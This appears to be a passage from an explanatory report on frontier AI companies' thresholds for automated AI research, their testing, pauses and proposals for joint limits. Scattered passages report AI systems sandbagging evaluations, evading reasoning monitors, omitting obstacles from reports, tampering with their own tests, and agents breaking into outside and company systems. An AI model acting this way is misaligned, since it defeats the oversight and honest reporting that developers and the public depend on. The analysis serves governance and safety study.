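| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by new model generations in a fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
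| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates | High security and a review of the safety case, including before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The human team | Very high security and the same review |

Anthropic has a single threshold, which a model can reach by either of two routes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a lower level and a higher one. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its review to internal use, explaining that a model that does research can pose risks before any customer has access to it.

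"Twice as fast" has a precise meaning in Anthropic's policy, which is as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. In the policy's example, computation grows threefold in a year and better algorithms make it three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. A doubled rate would produce

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

in one year, not 18. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is far more demanding. Applied to the same example, it would mean five years of progress in one, or $9^5$, which is about 59,000. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is therefore close to Anthropic's threshold but nowhere near OpenAI's Critical level.

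Doubling the rate of progress also takes more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. In the growth model for AI research with $\lambda = 0.6$, research effort would have to rise by a factor of $2^{1/0.6}$, or about 3.2, to double the rate.

Anthropic also requires that the doubling plausibly owe a lot to automated research, rather than to more staff or computing power, and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace as ideas became harder to find, but AI tools prevented the slowdown, research would be twice as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because progress would be steady and could well remain so.

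The rule covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, judging by future models and its overall progress. OpenAI has reached its own lower level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol while rating both Critical for cybersecurity, so a Critical rating doesn't always prevent a release.

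### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's policy has two lists of safeguards for automated research, the first of which contains the company's own plans. Anthropic will fund unconventional security projects to defend against the best-equipped attackers and keep central logs of all critical development work. AI systems will search those logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for Claude. Anthropic also wants its internal testers to get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined.

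The second list, which is much stricter, sets out what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to show. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would take roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the chance that a model has learned dangerous goals. Since AI systems may by then produce much of the safety evidence, the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

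Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the second list by itself, but the threshold does change some of its procedures. If a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version leaves out information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see the full report and publish an assessment.

### How the wording changed

According to Anthropic's policy page (2026), the company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, partly because the skill might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", a measure combining growth in computation with gains in efficiency.

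The higher level in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 already involved a doubled rate of progress, but compared it with a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. The policy put average growth in that period at about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of roughly a thousandfold. At the lower level, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with harmful goals and explained what it had done about them.

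On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. So it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the framework.

The current policy no longer has a threshold for models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher. A separate entry on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings now serves part of that threshold's purpose. It applies to models that companies rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, regardless of how they compare with a junior employee. But the research threshold now requires a change in the work or pace of an entire company, so a model could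 replace many junior researchers without crossing it.

Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to double the progress in AI's abilities, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Anthropic describes the threshold as an attempt to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and says this has been hard to put into practice.

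In April 2026, Google DeepMind changed how it sets the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework now covers research ability and misalignment in one section. Combining them makes sense, because a model that does much of a company's research has unusually good opportunities to act against the company. The framework also has a level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to conceal its actions and understand its own circumstances. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

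### The end of the unilateral pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite removed this promise.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

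Anthropic still commits, in two cases, to delaying a model that crosses the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

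Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company has the strongest incentive to skip safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation to make its models safer, but it has not promised to. As a weaker check, the policy requires the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, to approve the risk report if the company decides to go ahead largely because other developers create similar risks anyway.

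OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt at the Critical threshold. The halt's effectiveness depends on what safeguards OpenAI would accept as adequate, and according to the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the framework never defines them.

### Other companies and the law

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, which do not all treat this risk the same way. Amazon's 2025 policy covers AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of advanced models. Microsoft's has a threshold for general autonomy, described in terms of the length and difficulty of the work a model can do unaided. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research.

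The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four kinds of risk from their most capable models. Automated AI research comes under one of these, loss of control, which is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible causes of this risk.

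Signatories to the code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and test the model against them. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, act if it isn't, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code lets each company decide where to set the tiers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies. The framework has tiers for the code's four risks, including loss of control.

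California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by evading its developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It does not limit the speed of research or require the framework to include a threshold for automated AI research.

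However, SB 53 does cover models that a company uses only internally. The company's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. These rules matter for automated research because most of it happens inside companies, often with unreleased models.

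### Would the earlier systems count?

None of the systems that design agents, merge models or edit their own code would cross these thresholds by itself. Meta Agent Search and AFlow improved only the prompts and code around a fixed model, and Sakana AI's evolutionary merging mostly combined abilities that the parent models already had. The Darwin Gödel Machine and DGM-Hyperagents come closer to recursive self-improvement, but there is no evidence that either changed the pace of AI research at a large company.

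AlphaEvolve had a direct effect on a leading company's models when it cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Anthropic's example shows how far this is from a doubling. With a baseline factor of 9 a year, automated research would have to supply another factor of 9. If $n$ separate improvements each save 1 percent of the training time, then

$$0.99^{-n} = 9, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 9}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 219$$

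A company would need about 219 such savings in one year, each cutting different waste so that they add up. One AlphaEvolve result would not meet the threshold, but thousands of agents each making small improvements might, even if they all used ordinary methods.

The frameworks look at the effect on research because rules about particular methods would be too narrow or too broad. A rule against programs that rewrite themselves would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine but not a large group of agents that run experiments without changing their own code. A rule against using AI to build AI would cover nearly everyone in the field, since people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

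The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, is trying to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement more precisely. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to make that distinction and which arrangements of AI systems need stronger safeguards. According to IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

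If a framework judges by effects, the warning may come too late. One example OpenAI gives for its Critical level is a generational improvement every four weeks for several months. After three months at that pace, the company would have gone through three generations. OpenAI therefore also counts a superhuman research agent, which could appear earlier, and Anthropic includes acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed. These additions give more notice but rely more on judgment.

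The method can still matter for other safety rules. A self-editing agent may tamper with its own test, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did. That is a reason to monitor and restrict such an agent even if it doesn't speed up research.

### Arguments against the thresholds

Safety research is a kind of AI research, so restricting AI systems that do research could also slow work on safety. This could be a real loss, since agents have already outperformed human researchers on some safety problems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. On this view, automated researchers could make a company safer if it uses them mainly for safety work.

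The thresholds are compatible with that plan, since most of them require safeguards once an AI system has the ability, but don't forbid using it. But speeding up both kinds of research equally may not be enough. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away and the safeguards against it will take 18 months to develop. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the ability arrives after 6 months and the safeguards after 4.5, which cuts the margin between them from six months to about six weeks.

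Now suppose that 3 of the 18 months consist of work that AI can't speed up, such as people reviewing the evidence. The safeguards then take

$$\frac{15}{4} + 3 = 6.75 \text{ months}$$

and arrive about three weeks late. The company could give safety a larger share of its agents. If the other 15 months of work went six times as fast, the safeguards would take 5.5 months and be ready in time. But if the dangerous ability arrived in less than three months, no number of agents would be enough, and the company would have to slow the other research.

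The successes so far also come from safety problems where results can be scored, and mistakes in other work could go unnoticed. People would have to trust safety research by a model whose own safety is in question, which is why Anthropic's recommended standard requires developers to consider that the evidence may be tainted. The potential benefit to safety research is a good reason to give safety work a large share of AI labour, but it doesn't justify dropping the threshold, because the benefit depends on checks that the threshold is supposed to trigger.

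Another objection is that companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. The forum post on OpenAI's threshold criticises the framework for not explaining how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from today's models, which already surpass people at some narrow tasks. It also notes that in one 2026 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outside group had evaluated, and it calls for independent bodies to make the decision. Anthropic's repeated revisions show the same problem. Each change has a stated reason, but a company that writes the threshold, judges whether it has crossed it and can revise it has a commercial interest in all three steps. Required outside review only partly solves this problem, because reviewers can criticise Anthropic's decision but cannot overrule it.

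Anthropic's condition that automation must cause the speed-up is also questionable. If progress doubled because the company had bought many more chips, its testers would have just as little time for each model, yet the research threshold would not apply. Anthropic would presumably reply that a speed-up from chips lasts only as long as spending grows, whereas a feedback loop could continue by itself. That explains why the company watches for automation in particular, but a company worried about testing time also needs a rule for fast progress from any cause.

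Some critics think the thresholds permit too much. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that making AI research fully autonomous is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". People who share this view don't want companies to build such systems, whereas the frameworks mostly set conditions for building them.

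## How companies test for the thresholds and what follows

The developer currently decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, usually just before release, and gives its reasons in the model's system card. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported crossing one of their thresholds for AI research. OpenAI rated a single model, while Anthropic considered its future models and the pace of the whole company.

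### What the companies decided

In July 2026, none of the three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family reached the High level for AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests behind Astra's rating from assessments included only for information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is the first model at this level it has offered to outside users. This wording does not rule out that an unreleased model reached High earlier.

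OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models. Mowshowitz credits the company with more monitoring and alignment checks, but does not expect them to be enough when it matters most. Many of the internal safeguards date from July and August, when OpenAI responded to a security incident and then found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypts the model's saved versions and monitors all its work with tools, alerting people who can stop it. A new version also has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and at first only some staff can. These measures also suit a model that does AI research, because it too is a capable agent working inside the company's systems.

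Anthropic's system cards compare its models with its own staff. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model was still well below the level of the company's researchers and engineers. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5, which it considered about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 but not close to replacing research staff.

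In November, as Zinner reported, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had met its research threshold. Both findings can be true, because a company can also cross that threshold by doubling its rate of progress. A model that could not replace any researcher might still help all of them enough to do that, and comparing the model with individual employees would not reveal it.

Anthropic also restricts what customers can do. It released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and goes only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 also has a safeguard against being used to develop leading language models. Anthropic revised this safeguard so that triggering it hands the task to an Opus model. The safeguard makes it harder for outsiders to build a rival model with Fable 5, but it doesn't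 address the risks of sabotage and hidden faults in a successor, which arise inside the company.

The closest earlier document for Gemini 4 is Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which treats machine-learning research as one of four areas of severe risk. It is a poor guide to the newer model because it is a year old, and OpenAI's models went from below High to High in four months. The report also predates Google DeepMind's current framework, which sets "critical" levels for research ability but only a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness.

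### Why the judgement is hard

Models can reach the top of a benchmark in a year or two. Anthropic reports that SWE-bench scores rose in two years from the low single digits to roughly the highest achievable. Some benchmarks stop being useful well before 100 percent because they contain ambiguous or unsolvable questions. Once a model reaches the top of a test, the test can't show how much better the model is or whether it is still below a threshold.

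Longer tasks help for a while. METR's tests were already near their limit with Mythos Preview's 16-hour tasks, and Anthropic puts the doubling time for task length at about four months. A year has three such doublings, so by the end of it METR would need tasks of

$$16 \times 2^{3} = 128 \text{ hours}$$

or more than three working weeks each, which would make the comparison with people even more expensive.

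General benchmarks cannot replace tests for specific dangerous abilities. The Michael Dukakis Institute notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, when it could use tools. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent. OpenAI still rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so a model can have a dangerous specialised ability without leading on general knowledge. The same could be true of AI research.

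A model might also hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming on a test, which is called sandbagging. Suppose a company sets its limit at 70 percent of a set of research tasks. A model that can solve 80 percent but deliberately fails a quarter of those will score 60 percent and appear safe. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag undetected. OpenAI has not reported that the model does this without being pushed. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

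This makes good safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the explanation that GPT-6 Astra behaved better. But OpenAI also found that it was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the fall could come from missed violations. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 violations by one model and 40 of 100 by the next, flags fall by half even though behaviour hasn't changed. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

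GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Such omissions are a nuisance in ordinary software work, but in AI research they can distort the evidence used for the next decision, as the unreported reruns did in Epoch AI's InnovationEval test.

Evidence from inside the company has other weaknesses. Staff surveys are subjective, a speed-up can have several causes, and the company weighs all of this evidence itself.

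### What outsiders have found

Outside groups check parts of this work. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This is the most direct outside evidence on a research threshold, but readers can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes alignment tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research. It also includes a separate test by the institute of how well people can monitor the model. These tests measure whether a model behaves well, not how much AI research it can do, but they are relevant to the threshold because a company can safely use an automated researcher only if it can detect misconduct.

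In October 2026, AISI, as the institute is known, also examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other programs depend on. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, as posing very low alignment risk. Both findings can be true, since a model can misbehave without being likely to cause a catastrophe. But readers need the records behind a rating to interpret it, because "very low risk" could mean that the model rarely misbehaves, or that it misbehaves and safeguards contain the damage.

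### OpenAI's pause in July and August

A company that crosses a threshold may have to stop some of its work. OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, though because of security and not its threshold for AI research. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

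On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service that ran programs in separate environments during training, and later restored it with many more restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued, and some paused work resumed under stronger controls. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, the newest generation, went to experiments that tested the new safeguards.

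On August 7, early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity led to a second set of restrictions. Work on the model had to take place in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of graphics processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the number allotted to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline.

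These figures also show how large each part was. If Astra-class models had $A$ processors before the restrictions and other models had $B$, then

$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra-class models therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total before August 7 and about a tenth a week later, while the total fell by only about 2 percent. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, so they do not show what happened to the rest of its research.

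The restriction worked as a security measure because it moved work away from a model that might be dangerous and gave the company time to secure the rest. It would have done much less to slow AI research, because researchers with spare processors can test a training method on an older model and apply it to the newest one when the restrictions end. How much this helps depends on whether the method also works on a larger model, which is uncertain for the reasons Davidson gives.

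A company that wanted to slow its research as a whole would have to limit the total computing power used for research, or decide in advance what processors freed by new controls may be used for. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions of pace should cover how to use this idle computing power. A company could reserve it for safety work, but many safety experiments also train models, so the company would need rules about which experiments count as safety work.

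### Drawing a line around the process

A limit on AI research must define what it limits. "An AI system trains another AI system" is too broad a definition. Conitzer, a game theorist, asked a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one from scratch after a single prompt, then tried various improvements when asked, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, so nothing dangerous had happened, but the process still fit that definition.

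Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology separates such routine work from true recursive self-improvement by looking at configurations, meaning how people and AI systems are arranged. This approach lets an inspector see a configuration before it affects the pace of research. For example, an inspector could check whether a new model automatically replaces the one that designed it, and whether the system can start large training runs by itself. Meta Agent Search would not meet the first condition because the designer stays the same, and Conitzer's small model would meet neither.

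Human approval is a less reliable dividing line. At an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The group first had to define the term, including whether a process counts if people still approve each step. Conitzer doubts that this approval would mean much. Judges deciding on bail may already be reluctant to overrule a simple program that labels someone high-risk. A person asked to approve a superhuman system's plan for an even more capable one would find it even harder to object.

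The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over much of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the list was so varied because the members imagined different outcomes. One is a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mainly through computers. Another is AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. In the most extreme outcome, AI understands the world through concepts that people can't grasp, and it could not get useful feedback from people even if it tried. Better cybersecurity would help a lot in the first case and perhaps not at all in the last.

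Some researchers hope that AI could work out how to keep its successors safe, though Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear such work would not keep up with other AI progress. Conitzer's more basic objection is that if people hand over alignment research completely, building the system that takes it over is their last alignment work, and any mistake in it may go uncorrected. They would have to get that system right without understanding the situations it will face. OpenAI intends to use automated researchers for safety, but acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

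The AI Security Institute (AISI) is working on standards for AI developers. In October 2026, it published its view of which technical practices leading developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. Each company now uses its own tests and threshold wording, so shared standards would make companies easier to compare.

### Limits based on text prediction

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

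Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. If $L$ is the average loss per token, perplexity is $e^{L}$. For a model that gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of one half, one quarter and one eighth,

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} = \left(\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac18\right)^{-1/3} = 64^{1/3} = 4$$

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers can calculate perplexity during training with little compute, without waiting for a model to finish long tasks or relying on a judge's opinion.

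Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but argued against relying on the measure. He objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's loss figures, which barely separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, support this. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI moved processors to other models when it restricted Astra, and companies could similarly respond to a limit on pretraining by moving effort to a later stage of training.

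One way a company could game the measure is by changing the tokenizer. If a new tokenizer splits a passage into 90 tokens instead of 100, for example, perplexity can rise from 1.65 to 1.74 even though the model predicts the text equally well. Lower perplexity means a stronger model, so the company would appear to be further from the limit. Measuring the loss per character of text would fix this problem.

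Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, which it would have to share before other companies could use it. A published text could end up in training data, which would make a model look more capable than it is. A company that wanted its model to look less capable could remove similar text from the training data. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and run the tests, but it would need access to unreleased models.

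### Two developers with the same choice

Companies often argue that holding back is pointless if a rival goes ahead. Conitzer examines this argument with a game in which two developers each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process started causes expected damage $r$ to both developers. The table gives one developer's result for several values of $r$.

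| Who starts | Risks add up, $r = 1/4$ | Risks add up, $r = 3/4$ | Risks add up, $r = 3/2$ | Risks don't add up, $r = 3/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this developer | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the risks add up and $r$ is 1/4, each developer does better by starting, and both end up better off than if neither had. When $r$ is 3/4, each still does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up with −0.5 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual picture of an AI race. When $r$ is 3/2, a developer loses more than it gains by starting, even if the rival has already started, so a self-interested developer should hold off.

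In the last column, a second process adds no danger. This would be true if recursive self-improvement either always led to disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. If the rival holds off, starting lowers a developer's result from 0 to −0.5. If the rival has started, the danger already exists, and starting too raises the result from −1.5 to −0.5. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both start and one where neither does. Both developers prefer that neither starts, so each needs confidence that the other will hold off.

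Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. But if one lights candles anyway, the other is no safer sitting in the dark. Conitzer thinks habit could lead people into this situation, if small candles had always been harmless and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead with each new method.

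The truth probably lies between the two assumptions about risk, in Conitzer's view. The model extends easily to that case. Let a second process add a share $s$ of the first one's damage. A developer's gain from starting is then

$$1 - r \ \text{ if the rival holds off}, \qquad 1 - sr \ \text{ if the rival has started}$$

With $s = 1/2$, both developers benefit from a race if $r$ is below 2/3, and they face a Prisoner's Dilemma if it is between 2/3 and 1. If $r$ is between 1 and 2, they are in the position of the neighbours, and if it is above 2, neither should start. The argument that a rival will do it anyway therefore depends on $s$ as well as on $r$. It fails when $sr$ is greater than 1, because a second process would then do the developer more harm than good.

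In the model, both developers get the same benefits and have the same view of the risk, but real companies disagree about both. A developer that believes $r$ is 1/4 will start regardless of what its more worried rival does, and if the risks are not additive, the rival then does best by starting too. Better shared evidence about the risk could therefore matter as much as an agreement. Conitzer does not think such evidence exists yet, and believes no one can call recursive self-improvement safe until people understand its risks.

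### Conditions for a joint slowdown

Anthropic thinks slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and that the world should at least have the option. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. The statement includes no date or binding commitment.

Anthropic thinks a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others were complying. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. One company could pause at once, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in the lead.

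Checking compliance is the hardest part. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its chips and electricity have many other uses. A company that secretly continued its work could also gain the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that there isn't that much time with AI.

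In Conitzer's game, how much verification achieves depends on the risk. If the developers are in the position of the two neighbours, each wants to hold off as long as the other does, so reliable evidence that the rival has stopped is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it isn't, because a developer still gains 0.25 by starting alone. An agreement then also has to make cheating unprofitable. If the rival would detect the cheating and respond by starting too, the cheater would end up at −0.5. Suppose the benefits and damage build up evenly over time, and the cheater stays undetected for a share $f$ of the period. Cheating pays only if

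$$0.25f - 0.5(1-f) > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

In this simple case, slow verification could therefore still deter cheating. It would have to be much faster if a short lead were enough to win permanently, or if the damage came all at once.

The inspectors would also have to measure the right quantity. During the week in August when OpenAI cut the processors for its newest models by more than half, an inspector who checked only those models would have seen a large slowdown, even though the total number of processors in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed barely changed.
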